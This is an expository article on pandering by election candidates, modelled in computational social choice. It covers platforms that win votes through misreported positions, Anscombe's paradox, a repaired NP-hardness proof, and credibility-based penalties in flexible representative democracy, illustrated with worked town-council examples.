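# Pandering by election candidates: why misreporting preferences wins votes and how voters can penalise it

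## What pandering is and how an election on many issues is modelled

In the study of elections, pandering means announcing positions one does not hold to win votes. Suppose a town is electing its council and most residents want a cap on rents. One candidate thinks the cap would do harm, but she tells voters she supports it, wins a seat, and then votes against it. Some of the people who voted for her would not have if they had known her real view.

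Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have modelled this behaviour in rather different ways. A convenient starting point is the model in *Pandering in a (Flexible) Representative Democracy* (2022), by Sun, Masur and colleagues, a group of computer scientists at Tulane University. It distinguishes between what a candidate wants, what she announces and how she votes, and it covers many issues at once.

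### Positions, platforms and approvals

Every issue in the model is a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The preferences of a voter or candidate are a list of r digits, one for each of the r issues. A candidate's *true positions* are her own list, which only she knows, and her *platform* is the list she announces. A candidate panders if her platform differs from her true positions on at least one issue. Otherwise, she is honest.

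Voters judge candidates by comparing lists. The Hamming distance d between two lists is the number of places in which they differ. Their *agreement* is the share of the r issues on which they match, which equals 1 − d/r. The lists 110 and 100 differ in one place out of three, so their agreement is 2/3. A voter gives a candidate her *approval* when the agreement between her own list and the candidate's platform is above one half. Exactly one half, which is possible only when the number of issues is even, is not enough.

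Sun and colleagues took this approval rule from *Flexible representative democracy* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2024), a shorter version of which appeared in 2019. The rule is crude because it counts all issues the same, so a voter who cares only about rents has no way to show it. Abramowitz and Mattei describe their set-up as a toy model. However, anyone can use it to compute exactly how many votes a given lie gains or loses.

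A voter may approve of any number of candidates, including none. The k candidates with the most approvals form the committee, and a lottery settles ties. Sun and colleagues call this procedure *k-approval*, but Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2013), in *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy*, use the same name for a rule that gives candidates points according to their places in each voter's ranking.

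After the election, the committee decides the r issues one by one. A *round* consists of an election and the decisions made before the next election. To judge the result, both groups of researchers compare the committee's decisions with the *issue-wise majority*, the list of what most voters want on each issue separately. Abramowitz and Mattei choose this standard because a direct vote on every issue would produce the same list if everybody took part.

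### A case with three issues

Suppose the town has five voters and three issues to decide: the rent cap, a bus lane and a new stadium. The candidate opposes the cap, wants the bus lane and opposes the stadium, so her true positions are 010. The table shows each voter's list and how closely it agrees with each of three platforms she might announce.

| Voter | Voter's list | Honest platform 010 | One lie: 110 | Two lies: 111 |
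|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 101 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 111 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| D | 100 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| E | 011 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Approvals | | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If she is honest, only A and E approve of her. If she misreports her view of the rent cap, she gains C and D but loses E, the one voter who shares her real view of the cap. If she misreports her view of the stadium as well, four of the five voters approve of her. Her reported platform is then 111, which is also the issue-wise majority here, and none of the eight possible platforms does better. The issue-wise majority is not always the best platform, though, and Sun and colleagues proved that finding the best one is computationally hard in general. With one seat to fill and a single rival who has three approvals, she loses if she is honest, faces a coin toss after one lie and wins after two.

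Once elected, she votes 010. Voter B approved of her because they seemed to agree on two of the three issues, but she votes against B's position on all three. If she is the only committee member, the town's decisions match the issue-wise majority only on the bus lane.

The example closely follows the assumptions of Sun and colleagues. In their model, some candidates are strategic and the rest always tell the truth. A strategic candidate is either *selfish*, wanting decisions to match her own positions, or *malicious*, wanting them to go against the voter majority on every issue. Strategic candidates know every voter's list but not what their rivals will announce, so they try to get as many approvals as possible instead of just enough to beat the strongest opponent.

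The model also assumes that all representatives vote according to their true positions once in office. This exposes every lie by a winner, but the lies of losing candidates are never discovered. In reality, a councillor who falsely claimed to support the rent cap could vote for it anyway and keep her reputation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it for later work.

### Two ways for a committee to decide

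In a *representative democracy* (RD), voters elect a committee of representatives. Each representative has one vote on every issue, and a simple majority decides.

In a *flexible representative democracy* (FRD), voters also elect a committee, but each voter has one unit of voting weight to divide among the representatives and may divide it differently on each issue. The representatives vote with the weights they receive, and the side with more weight wins.

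Abramowitz and Mattei designed FRD to range from RD to direct democracy. By default, each voter's unit of weight spreads equally over the committee, so if nobody changes anything, the result is an ordinary RD. If every voter gives the whole unit to a representative who votes exactly as that voter would, the outcome is the same as in a direct vote. FRD also lets voters respond to pandering sooner. Residents who find out that their councillor lied about the rent cap can move their weight to other councillors before the council decides on the stadium, whereas in an RD they have to wait for the next election.

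### Three meanings of the word

People use "pandering" for at least three kinds of conduct, and arguments about whether it is harmful often mix them up.

A false platform is the conduct described so far. The candidate announces one thing and wants another.

*Pandering in office*, by contrast, is when an official takes a popular decision against her own judgement to keep her post. In Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), a study of when officials should face re-election, an official panders by choosing an action because it is popular and not because it is right for society. Kenneth Shotts, a Stanford political economist quoted by Newswise on his research into American presidents, says a president panders when he follows public opinion while believing that doing so is not in the voters' interest. Shotts calls the opposite leadership. In the town, a councillor would pander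 in this sense if she expected the cap to dry up the supply of flats but voted for it anyway with the next election in mind.

Such a case makes sense only if voters can be wrong. Maskin and Tirole assume that one of two actions is better for the public, that the official knows which, and that voters have only a reasonable guess. In the model with lists of 0s and 1s, voters can't be wrong, because a voter's position is simply what the voter wants. The harm from a false platform is that voters don't get what they asked for, whereas an official who panders in office harms voters by doing what they asked for when the other action would have been better for them.

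The remaining case is ordinary *responsiveness*, in which a politician learns what the voters want, adopts it as her position and acts on it. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue in their book *Politicians Don't Pander* that critics use the word *pandering* "to belittle government responsiveness to public opinion". They think politicians do not let polls determine policy, and should let them do so more.

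Whether responsiveness deserves blame depends on what one thinks a representative's job is. Maskin and Tirole side with George Clymer, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who held that it was "to think for and not with his constituents". They also note that many eighteenth-century voters took the opposite view and gave their deputies binding instructions, in France and in the American states before 1787. A false platform harms voters on either view, because it misinforms those who are choosing a candidate for her judgement and leaves the others without a representative who will carry out their instructions.

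Responsiveness and pandering can be hard to tell apart in real cases, because the same vote can be either, depending on the legislator's reasons. On 1 February 2017 the British House of Commons voted on leaving the European Union, after a referendum in which the majority had chosen to leave. Sønderholm (2019), in *Flip-Flopping in a Representative Democracy*, uses that vote to ask whether a legislator may legitimately vote with the majority after publicly arguing for the opposite view. Such a legislator has not misled anyone about her position, since her earlier statements were sincere and voters could read them. She is being responsive if she now believes that the referendum ought to settle the matter, but she is pandering in office if she still thinks leaving is a mistake for her constituents and votes for it to save her seat.

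Strictly speaking, a candidate misreports only when the platform she announces differs from her true position. An official who panders in office may well hide what sort of person she is, since voters try to infer this from her decisions. But she need not have said anything untrue, and there may be no statement to check her vote against.

### Other ways to influence an election

*Computational social choice* is the branch of computer science that studies voting rules and how people can exploit them. Its researchers mostly studied other actors before they turned to misreporting by candidates. Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules*, classify the known tactics by who uses them and what they act on. Voters can cast insincere ballots (manipulation). An outsider can pay voters to change their votes (bribery), and whoever runs the election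 can add or remove voters or candidates (control). Candidates can choose whether to stand (*strategic candidacy*).

Lang and colleagues leave blank the place in their scheme for candidates who act on votes, where a false platform would fit. A false platform differs from manipulation because every ballot is sincere. Voters B and C in the example truthfully report what they think of the candidate, but she has told them something false. A briber has a budget and pays for each vote, while a single false announcement can change many voters' minds together and costs nothing in a single election.

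Strategic candidacy is the problem most closely related to pandering. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, showed that it is nearly impossible to prevent through the choice of voting procedure. For elections with three or more potential candidates, they require only that a procedure satisfy unanimity, meaning that a candidate whom all voters put first must win. Unless such a procedure makes one voter a dictator, some candidate who cannot win can sometimes change the winner by dropping out.

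A small example in a 1998 draft by Dutta and colleagues shows how a candidate can change the winner by withdrawing. Three voters rank candidates a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab. They first choose between a and b, and the winner then meets c. Looking ahead, the voters see that a would lose to c and that b would beat c, so the first vote is in effect a choice between b and c, and b wins. If c withdraws, a beats b by two to one. A candidate c who prefers a to b therefore has good reason to withdraw. Politicians do this in practice. Lang and colleagues mention that François Bayrou withdrew from the 2017 French presidential election to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round.

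Candidate c changes the result without deceiving anybody. Dutta and colleagues take the voters' rankings of the candidates as given, and a candidate can alter them only by standing or withdrawing. Sun and colleagues identify this as the difference from their own work, in which candidates always stand and choose how to appear.

On that basis, Sun and colleagues describe their model as the first formal model of pandering in computational social choice. They posted it in November 2022 and published it at a conference on artificial intelligence in 2023. They rightly limit the claim to that field, because political economists had modelled campaign statements that need not be true well before. Maskin and Tirole added campaign promises to their model in 2004 and concluded that promises can help or harm the public, depending on how badly officials want to hold office. In the older Hotelling–Downs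 games, candidates pick a point on a line from left to right to attract votes. In the classic form of these games, candidates have no convictions of their own, so they have nothing to misreport. Sun and colleagues added the combination of many separate issues, a committee that then decides them, and voters who can respond over a series of elections.

### Why the false platform wins

A candidate has an incentive to pander if voters see only her platform and lying carries no penalty. With r yes-or-no issues there are 2 to the power r possible platforms, which makes 8 for three issues and 512 for nine. One of them matches her true positions. She can search the whole set for the platform with the most approvals, which will have more than the honest one unless the honest one is already among the best. She also gives up nothing in policy, because she can vote as she pleases once elected.

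The argument has limits even within one election. A candidate who would win honestly gains no seat by lying, and one who misjudges what voters want may lie in the wrong direction. The calculation also leaves out any dislike a candidate may have of lying. The advantage shrinks as other candidates copy the lie. If every candidate in the town announced 111, each would have four approvals, the lottery would fill the seat, and the voters would learn nothing from the campaign.

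If there is only one election, none of this gives her a reason to be honest. Sun, Masur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Delegating Votes Protect Against Pandering Candidates?*, a shorter presentation of the model, that the damage depends on how much voters know about the dishonesty, how they react to it and what means they have to respond. The voters in the example learn of the lie only when the councillor votes against the rent cap, which is too late to respond in a single election. If she wants a second term, she will have to ask the same five people for their approval again.

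## Mathematics of one election: which false platform wins most approval

In a single election, a candidate faces no penalty for lying, so she only has to decide which platform to announce. The obvious choice is to take the majority position on each issue. Sun and colleagues call this greedy pandering and use it as a baseline for cleverer strategies. It usually works, but it does badly in some electorates.

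### What a candidate gains by copying the majority

In their main simulations, Sun and colleagues use 50 voters and 9 issues, and each voter's position on each issue is decided by a coin flip. A voter approves of any candidate whose platform matches the voter's positions on at least five issues.

An honest candidate whose positions are also set by coin flips matches a given voter on each issue with probability 1/2. With nine issues, she can't match exactly half, so five or more matches are as likely as four or fewer. Each voter therefore approves with probability 1/2, and she can expect 25 approvals.

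A candidate who copies the majority does better, because each voter's own preference helps determine the majority. On a single issue, the number of voters who want 1 averages 25, and its average distance from 25 is 25 × C(50, 25) / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 2.81, where C(50, 25) is the number of ways to choose 25 voters out of 50. The larger side therefore has 27.81 voters on average, and a given voter belongs to it with probability 27.81/50, or 0.556. If the voters split 25 to 25, the candidate can take either side without affecting this figure.

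The issues are independent, so the number of matches with a given voter follows a binomial distribution with nine trials:

| Matches out of 9 | Honest candidate (0.5 per issue) | Majority-copier (0.556 per issue) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.260 |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.217 |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Probability of approval | 0.500 | 0.636 |
| Expected approvals from 50 voters | 25.0 | 31.8 |

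The copier gains about seven approvals by misreporting, on average, four or five of her nine positions. This is a large gain, because the honest candidate's total has a standard deviation of about 3.5 and reaches 32 approvals only about 3% of the time.

Copying probably works better in real elections than in this example, where voters' positions are coin flips and each majority arises by chance. With 5,000 such voters, the copier's expected share of approvals would fall from 64% to about 51%. If each of 50 voters instead took the popular side of each issue with probability 3/4, a copier could expect about 48 approvals, while an honest candidate with coin-flip positions would still expect 25.

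### Anscombe's paradox

A candidate who copies the majority on every issue maximises the total number of matches between her platform and the voters' lists. However, she needs approvals, and a voter approves of her only if they agree on more than half of the issues. Further matches with the same voter gain her nothing.

*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) gives an example with five voters and three issues in which copying fails. The table shows how closely each voter agrees with three possible platforms.

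| Voter's list | Platform 111 | Platform 000 | Platform 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 001 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Total matches | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Approvals | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Three of the five voters want 1 on each issue, so the issue-wise majority is 111. Only two voters approve of that platform, while three approve of 000, which goes against the majority on every issue. Most voters can be in the minority on most issues, as three are here. This is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who described it in 1976. The best platforms are 110, 101 and 011, with four approvals each. Platform 111 has more matches with voters' preferences in total, but six of its nine matches are with the last two voters, who would have approved with two each.

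Because of this paradox, pandering can improve the result by the standard that Sun and colleagues use. Suppose two candidates stand for one seat, and their true positions are 111 and 000. If both are honest, the second wins by three approvals to two and decides every issue against the majority. If the first misreports her view of the third issue and announces 110, she wins with four approvals, votes 111 in office and gives the town the majority position on every issue. The voters may still not welcome this, because three of the five disagree with two of her three decisions.

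With more voters, a candidate can lose more approvals by following the majority on every issue. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives an example with nine voters and seven issues, where five or six voters favour "yes" on each issue. A candidate who says "yes" to all seven gets four approvals. If she says "no" on the first two, where the majority is only five to four, she gets eight. Fritsch presents such results as a mathematical treatment of the limits of populism, in the sense of a party always trying to follow majority opinion.

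### When the paradox cannot occur

Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities, averaged across the issues, include at least three quarters of the voters.

If the majority averages at least 3/4 of voters across the issues, then at least half the voters approve of the platform that takes the majority's side on every issue. If fewer than half approved, the average voter would agree with the platform on less than 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 of the issues, because those who approve agree with it on at most all the issues and the others on at most half. But the average voter's share of agreement equals the average size of the majority, which is at least 3/4, so at least half must approve.

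The rule's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the coin-flip electorate, the average majority is only 56%, far below the threshold, but copying still gains seven approvals on average.

Even when Wagner's rule applies, a candidate who copies the majority view on every issue can win fewer approvals than one who departs from it. Suppose five of eight voters have the list 111 and the other three have 100, 010 and 001. Six of the eight want 1 on each issue, so every majority is exactly three quarters. Platform 111 gets five approvals, but 110 gets seven. The rule guarantees only that the copier has at least as many supporters as opponents, which may not be enough against rivals.

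Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also report a result by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues (exactly √2 − 1). A divided electorate will not meet this condition, and a candidate would need to know each voter's list to check it.

### How far a platform with majority support may have to stray

If a platform that matches the majority on every issue fails to win majority support, a candidate can depart from the majority on some issues. Fritsch proved that she never has to do so on as many as half of the issues. For any electorate and any number of issues t, some platform has majority support and agrees with the issue-wise majority on at least (t + 1)/2 issues, rounded up if t is even, which is at least five issues out of nine.

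An example with 17 voters and nine issues shows that no better guarantee is possible. Nine voters each want 1 on only one issue, a different one for each voter, and the other eight want 1 on everything. Nine of the 17 therefore want 1 on each issue, so the issue-wise majority is all 1s. A platform with six or more 1s gets only eight approvals. A platform with exactly five gets 13, the most any platform can get. The five-voter table above is the smallest case of the same construction.

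Fritsch showed that the required platform exists but not how to find it quickly. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer filled the gap with a new proof. They consider all platforms that side with the majority on more than half the issues and give each platform two kinds of score:

- Its *lean* is the number of issues on which it takes the majority's side, minus the number on which it doesn't. The lean of every platform under consideration is positive.
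- Its *fit* with a voter is the number of matches with that voter's list, minus the number of mismatches.

Averaged over these platforms, the total fit with all voters cannot be negative, because the platforms lean towards the positions that more voters hold.

For each voter, the average fit equals the average lean, with the lean counted as positive when the voter approves of the platform and negative when the voter opposes it. This holds because reversing a platform that the voter approves of, on every issue where the voter disagrees with the majority, swaps its lean and its fit, and the voter still approves. If the voter opposes a platform, reversing it on every issue where the voter agrees with the majority swaps the two scores and changes their signs, and the voter still opposes it.

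Summing over the voters shows that the average of lean × (supporters − opponents) cannot be negative either. Since the lean is always positive, some platform has at least as many supporters as opponents. If voters split unequally on any issue, some platform has more supporters than opponents.

The same averages yield a method that runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The method settles the platform one issue at a time, always choosing a position that keeps the expected lead over the opponents at zero or above. But Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a platform exists with even one more issue of agreement than the guarantee. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a vast class of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

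### Voters who care more about some issues

All of this assumes that voters count every issue equally. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) allows issues to have different weights. A voter then supports a platform that matches their views on issues carrying more than half of the total weight.

If all voters share the same issue weights, some platform with majority support still agrees with the issue-wise majority on issues that carry more than half of the total weight. This guarantee fails when weights differ between voters, even if there are only two kinds of voter.

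In a small case adapted from their construction, five voters all want a bus lane. Two of them favour a rent cap and give it 90% of their weight, while the other three oppose the cap and give it 55%. By weight, the cap has a majority of 1.8 to 1.65. But any platform that includes the cap loses the three opponents, because each of them cares more about the cap than about the bus lane. To win majority support, a candidate has to reject the cap and so go against the weighted majority on an issue that carries 69% of the total weight. With more voters, this share can come as close to 100% as one likes.

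Wagner's rule is more robust: Baharav and colleagues proved that an average majority of three quarters still rules out the paradox under both kinds of weights, provided that the majorities are also measured by weight. With majorities that large, the platform that takes the majority position on every issue has at least as many supporters as opponents, even if voters disagree about which issues matter. When majorities are narrow, a candidate who looks only at the headline figures may misjudge a group that cares mostly about one issue.

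### Why the best platform is hard to find

Sun and colleagues call the candidate's task *Maximum Approval Pandering*. Given every voter's list on r issues, she has to find a platform that maximises the number of voters whose lists agree with it on more than r/2 issues. They correctly state that this task is NP-hard, but their printed proof contains a repairable error.

The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, *Max 2-SAT*. An instance has n variables, each either true or false, and m clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂", each joining two different variables. The task is to choose values that make as many clauses as possible true. The proof turns any instance into an electorate whose most popular platform gives the answer, so a fast method for Maximum Approval Pandering would also be a fast method for Max 2-SAT.

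Each of the n variables gets a pair of issues, where 01 represents true and 10 represents false. There is also one last issue on which every voter wants 1. The candidate can only gain by announcing 1 there, so only the other 2n positions matter. A voter approves if the platform differs from the voter's list in at most n of them.

Each clause has one voter, whose list contains two 1s and is otherwise 0. For each variable in the clause, the voter's pair is 01 if the variable appears plainly and 10 if it appears with "not". A platform with exactly one 1 in each pair has n 1s. If it shares h of the voter's two 1s, it differs from the voter's list in n + 2 − 2h places. The voter therefore approves if h is at least 1, which is exactly when the clause is true.

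The proof must still ensure that the best platform has exactly one 1 in each pair. It does this by adding large groups of identical voters whose approval the candidate must keep.

#### The error in the printed proof

Sun and colleagues adapted their proof from one by Neal Young. With four variables, their version uses m + 1 copies of each of six lists: 00000000, 11111111, 01010101, 10101010, 00110011 and 11001100. They state that a platform must have 01 or 10 in every pair to differ from each of the six lists in at most four places.

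The platform 11000011 is a counterexample. It differs from each of the six lists in exactly four places, yet its pairs are 11, 00, 00 and 11. At most three of the four clauses "x₁ or x₄", "not x₁ or x₄", "x₁ or not x₄" and "not x₁ or not x₄" can be true at once, but 11000011 wins all four clause voters because a pair of 11 counts as both true and false.

The six lists also exclude platforms that ought to qualify. For example, 01010101 encodes all four variables as true, but it differs from 10101010 in all eight places and so loses m + 1 voters.

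#### A repaired proof

Using different lists for the large groups fixes the problem. There are now n + 2 of these groups, each made of m + 1 copies of one list: the all-0 list, the all-1 list and, for each pair, the list with 11 in that pair and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose a platform wins all of these groups. It must then be within n places of both the all-0 list and the all-1 list, so it has exactly n 1s. It differs from the list for a given pair in n + 2 − 2s places, where s is the number of 1s it has in that pair, so s must be at least 1. Since there are n pairs and n 1s, each pair has exactly one. Conversely, a platform with exactly one 1 in each pair differs from every one of these lists in exactly n places and wins all the groups. Adding m + 1 copies of the opposite of each pair's list would rule out 11 directly, which is harmless but unnecessary because the count of 1s already rules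 it out.

A platform that meets the condition has (n + 2)(m + 1) approvals from the large groups and one more for each true clause. Any other platform loses at least one whole group of m + 1 voters, and the m clause voters are too few to replace them. The most popular platform therefore encodes the variable values that make the most clauses true. The election has (n + 2)(m + 1) + m voters and 2n + 1 issues, so building it takes polynomial time. This proves that Maximum Approval Pandering is NP-hard.

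The smallest interesting case has two variables and the four possible clauses on them, giving 24 voters and five issues. The table compares an announcement that both variables are true with an attempt to cheat.

| Voters | List | Number | Platform 01011 (both true) | Platform 11001 (cheating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 00001 | 5 | approve | approve |
| All 1 | 11111 | 5 | approve | approve |
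| First pair | 11001 | 5 | approve | approve |
| Second pair | 00111 | 5 | approve | reject |
| x₁ or x₂ | 01011 | 1 | approve | approve |
| not x₁ or x₂ | 10011 | 1 | approve | approve |
| x₁ or not x₂ | 01101 | 1 | approve | approve |
| not x₁ or not x₂ | 10101 | 1 | reject | approve |
| Approvals | | 24 | 23 | 19 |

The cheating platform wins all four clause voters but loses a group of five.

Biologists face the same mathematical problem when they look for a genetic sequence that is close to as many samples as possible. In *On Approximating String Selection Problems with Outliers*, Boucher, Landau and colleagues (2012) also start from Max 2-SAT, but they choose the lists for their large group at random. They prove the stronger result that no fast method can guarantee to come within a factor of 1.001 of the maximum, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised method that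 never gives a wrong answer. Adding one issue that everybody agrees on turns their lists into an electorate of the kind used here, so the result applies to pandering too. They also correct a 2000 paper whose proof relied on a result that does not cover lists of 0s and 1s.

### Why hardness gives voters little protection

It would help if the difficulty of the calculation kept candidates honest. Baharav and colleagues find similar reassurance in a related result. They proved that it is computationally hard to tell whether any platform can beat the issue-wise majority in a direct vote between the two. They suggest that a group which adopts the majority's positions need not fear such a challenge, because the challenger would be hard to find.

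NP-hardness offers little protection against pandering, because it describes how the work grows in the worst case as the number of issues and voters increases. With nine issues there are only 512 platforms, and comparing each with 50 voters takes about 230,000 comparisons of single digits, which a laptop finishes almost at once. With 30 issues there are about a billion platforms, still within reach of an ordinary computer. The learning candidates in Sun and colleagues' simulations routinely solve a version of the problem with a cap on the number of lies. Hardness would start to matter only for a manifesto with 60 or more separate positions, and only if the electorate had no structure that simplified the search.

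A candidate can also do well without finding the best platform. If the number of issues is odd, every voter approves either a given platform or its exact opposite, but not both, because she agrees with only one of them on more than half the issues. The two platforms' approvals therefore add up to the number of voters, so at least one of them wins approval from half the electorate or more. An honest candidate with 20 approvals out of 50 could get 30 by reversing all her positions. No platform can win more approvals than there are voters, so the better of the two always has at least half as many approvals as the best platform. This guarantee can fail when the number of issues is even. With two issues and one voter for each of the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11, every platform gets just one approval out of four.

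Lack of information is probably a bigger obstacle for a panderer than computing time. She needs only one poll result per issue to copy the majority, but to do better she has to know which combinations of positions individual voters hold, and she can't learn that from separate polls on each issue. In the five-voter example, each poll would show 60% in favour. The poll results would be the same if three voters had the list 111 and two had 000, but then 111 would get three approvals instead of two, and no other platform could beat it.

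## Two penalties in theory: lost credibility and adjustable voting weights

To penalise pandering, Sun and colleagues extend their model to many rounds and let voters remember earlier ones. In both RD and FRD, voters trust a representative less once they catch her in a lie, and they may refuse to approve of her next time. In FRD, they can also cut her voting weight immediately. Both penalties depend on one number, the candidate's credibility.

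### How credibility falls and recovers

A candidate's *credibility* h lies between 0 and 1, and all voters hold the same view of it. Every candidate starts at 1. After that:

- each vote against her platform multiplies a representative's credibility by β₁, a number between 0 and 1;
- each vote in line with her platform multiplies it by 1 + β₂;
- each round out of office multiplies a candidate's credibility by 1 + β₃, because voters gradually forget.

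A low β₁ means that voters punish lies harshly. Sun and colleagues state that credibility never exceeds 1, but their printed formulas take the maximum of 1 and the new value, which would return a proven liar to full credibility after a single honest vote. They must mean the minimum.

At each election, a voter multiplies her agreement with a platform by the candidate's credibility, and she approves if the result is above one half. Sun and colleagues set β₂ to 0.003 and β₃ to 0.01, and compare β₁ values of 0.9 and 0.95. With nine issues, the number of lies a voter will tolerate depends on how much of the platform she likes. The table assumes no honest votes between lies.

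| Issues on which voter and platform agree | Credibility the candidate needs | Lies that lose this voter, β₁ = 0.9 | Lies that lose this voter, β₁ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | above 0.90 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 of 9 | above 0.75 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 of 9 | above 0.64 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 of 9 | above 0.56 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 of 9 | above 0.50 | 7 | 14 |

A candidate who tells seven lies at the harsher rate, or fourteen at the milder one, therefore loses the approval of every voter, even those who like her whole platform.

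In practice she loses support much sooner, because few voters agree with any platform on all nine issues. The candidate who copies the majority among 50 voters with coin-flip preferences usually tells four or five lies. If she wins, one term at β₁ = 0.9 leaves her credibility at roughly 0.6 to 0.67. If she copies the majority again at the next election, she can expect between two and eight approvals, down from about 32. At β₁ = 0.95 her credibility after one term is around 0.8 and she can expect about 19. Both results are well below the 25 approvals an honest newcomer can expect, so copying the majority on every issue helps her only at the first election.

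The penalty is weaker when a term has few issues. In the town with five voters, the councillor announced 111, won four approvals and voted 010. At β₁ = 0.9, two lies and one honest vote leave her credibility at 0.81. Suppose the next term has three new issues and everyone's list is the same as before. The voters who agree with two thirds of her platform now calculate 2/3 × 0.81 = 0.54, which is still above one half, so she keeps all four approvals. After a second term of the same conduct, her credibility falls to 0.66 and only voter C still approves of her.

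Credibility is designed to recover slowly. With nine issues per term, a representative needs four full terms of honest votes (36) to make up for one lie at β₁ = 0.9, or two terms (18) at 0.95. Someone who lies on one issue every term keeps losing credibility, and at β₁ = 0.9 she has no approvals left after nine terms. Because credibility is capped, a councillor with 20 spotless years loses as much from her first lie as a newcomer does.

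A candidate's credibility recovers slowly while she is out of office. A candidate whom voters have just shut out at β₁ = 0.9 has a credibility of 0.48. It rises above one half again after five rounds, or after three at β₁ = 0.95. She can then be elected in principle, but at first only voters who agree with her on every issue can approve of her. To win back voters who agree with her on five issues out of nine, she would have to wait 64 rounds, which is more than 250 years if elections are held every four years.

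The approval rule is better understood as a punishment than as an estimate of what the candidate will do. Suppose a voter treated credibility h as the probability that any announced position is true. If she agrees with a share a of the platform, she should expect to agree with a share ha + (1 − h)(1 − a) of the candidate's actual votes, which is above one half whenever a and h both are. She would approve of a candidate with a credibility of 0.6 and a platform she likes on five issues out of nine, because she can expect to agree with 51% of the candidate's votes. A voter following the rule of Sun and colleagues would reject the same candidate. The two kinds of voter behave alike only when they agree with the whole platform.

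### How voters divide their weight

In a representative democracy, a councillor who does not plan to stand again has nothing to fear from losing her credibility. Abramowitz and Mattei give this as a reason for letting voters shift their voting weight among representatives during the term.

Sun and colleagues assume that each voter uses this power on every issue. She gives nothing to representatives on the other side, and she divides her one unit of weight among those on her own side in proportion to their credibility. If S is the set of representatives who take her side, representative c receives

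w(c) = h(c) ÷ (the sum of h over all representatives in S).

Suppose a resident wants the rent cap and three councillors say they do too, with credibilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.6. These add up to 2.5, so she divides each by 2.5 and gives the councillors 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24 of her unit.

The printed formula has two slips. The sum runs over all candidates, but the weights add up to one only if it runs over the elected committee. More seriously, the formula compares the voter's position with the representative's true position, which voters can't see before the representative votes. If they could, no voter would give weight to a representative about to vote against her, and liars would do no harm through the weights, whatever the value of β₁. Yet Sun and colleagues report that FRD does worse than RD when voters ignore lies, and they explain this by the weight voters give to candidates with false platforms,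 which only makes sense if voters go by announced positions.

When all representatives are honest and each side of an issue has at least one, this way of dividing weight always gives the result the majority wants. All the voters in the majority place their whole units with representatives who vote as they wish, so their side receives more than half of the weight. Credibility does not change the result, because it only affects how weight is shared among representatives who vote alike. For example, if 30 of 50 voters want the rent cap but four of the five councillors honestly oppose it, an RD rejects the cap by four votes to one, while an FRD adopts it by 30 units to 20.

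Abramowitz and Mattei call an issue *covered* if at least one representative sides with the voter majority. If an issue is not covered, no weighting can produce the outcome the majority wants, because every representative votes against it. Uncovered issues should be rare. If five representatives' positions are independent coin flips, all five oppose the majority on one issue in 32.

### A liar who tips the balance

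The same flexibility can backfire when a representative lies. Suppose again that 30 of the 50 voters want the rent cap and 20 do not. Three of the five councillors honestly support it and one honestly opposes it. The fifth says she supports it but will vote against it.

In an RD the cap passes by three votes to two. In an FRD, each of its 30 supporters divides her unit among the four councillors who say they are in favour. If all four have full credibility, each receives 7.5 units. The three honest ones together cast 22.5 units for the cap. The liar casts her 7.5 units against it, even though they came from voters who want the cap. The honest opponent casts another 20 against, and the cap fails by 27.5 to 22.5.

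Now suppose the same situation occurs repeatedly, and the liar's credibility falls each time she votes. If her credibility is h and the others' is still 1, the honest supporters hold 90/(3 + h) units in total. They need more than 25, so h must be below 0.6. The table tracks the count at β₁ = 0.9.

| Lies exposed so far | Liar's credibility | Weight for the cap | Weight against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
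| 0 | 1 | 22.5 | 27.5 | fails |
| 1 | 0.90 | 23.1 | 26.9 | fails |
| 2 | 0.81 | 23.6 | 26.4 | fails |
| 3 | 0.73 | 24.1 | 25.9 | fails |
| 4 | 0.66 | 24.6 | 25.4 | fails |
| 5 | 0.59 | 25.1 | 24.9 | passes |

So the majority loses five decisions before it starts to win. At β₁ = 0.95 it loses ten, which is more than a whole term of nine issues, and the liar's credibility is then so close to 0.6 that one honest vote lifts it back above. A liar could stay just above 0.6 by telling the truth on issues she doesn't care about, although she would have to cast 18 or 36 honest votes for each lie.

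The example depends on a small committee and a modest majority. With one liar, the majority wins if her credibility relative to that of her honest colleagues is below a threshold. That threshold is the number of honest colleagues multiplied by the majority's lead as a share of the electorate, which in the example is 3 × 20% = 0.6. With six honest supporters on a larger committee, the threshold would be 1.2, and a single liar could not defeat the cap even at full credibility. The same is true with three honest supporters if 34 of the 50 voters want the cap instead of 30.

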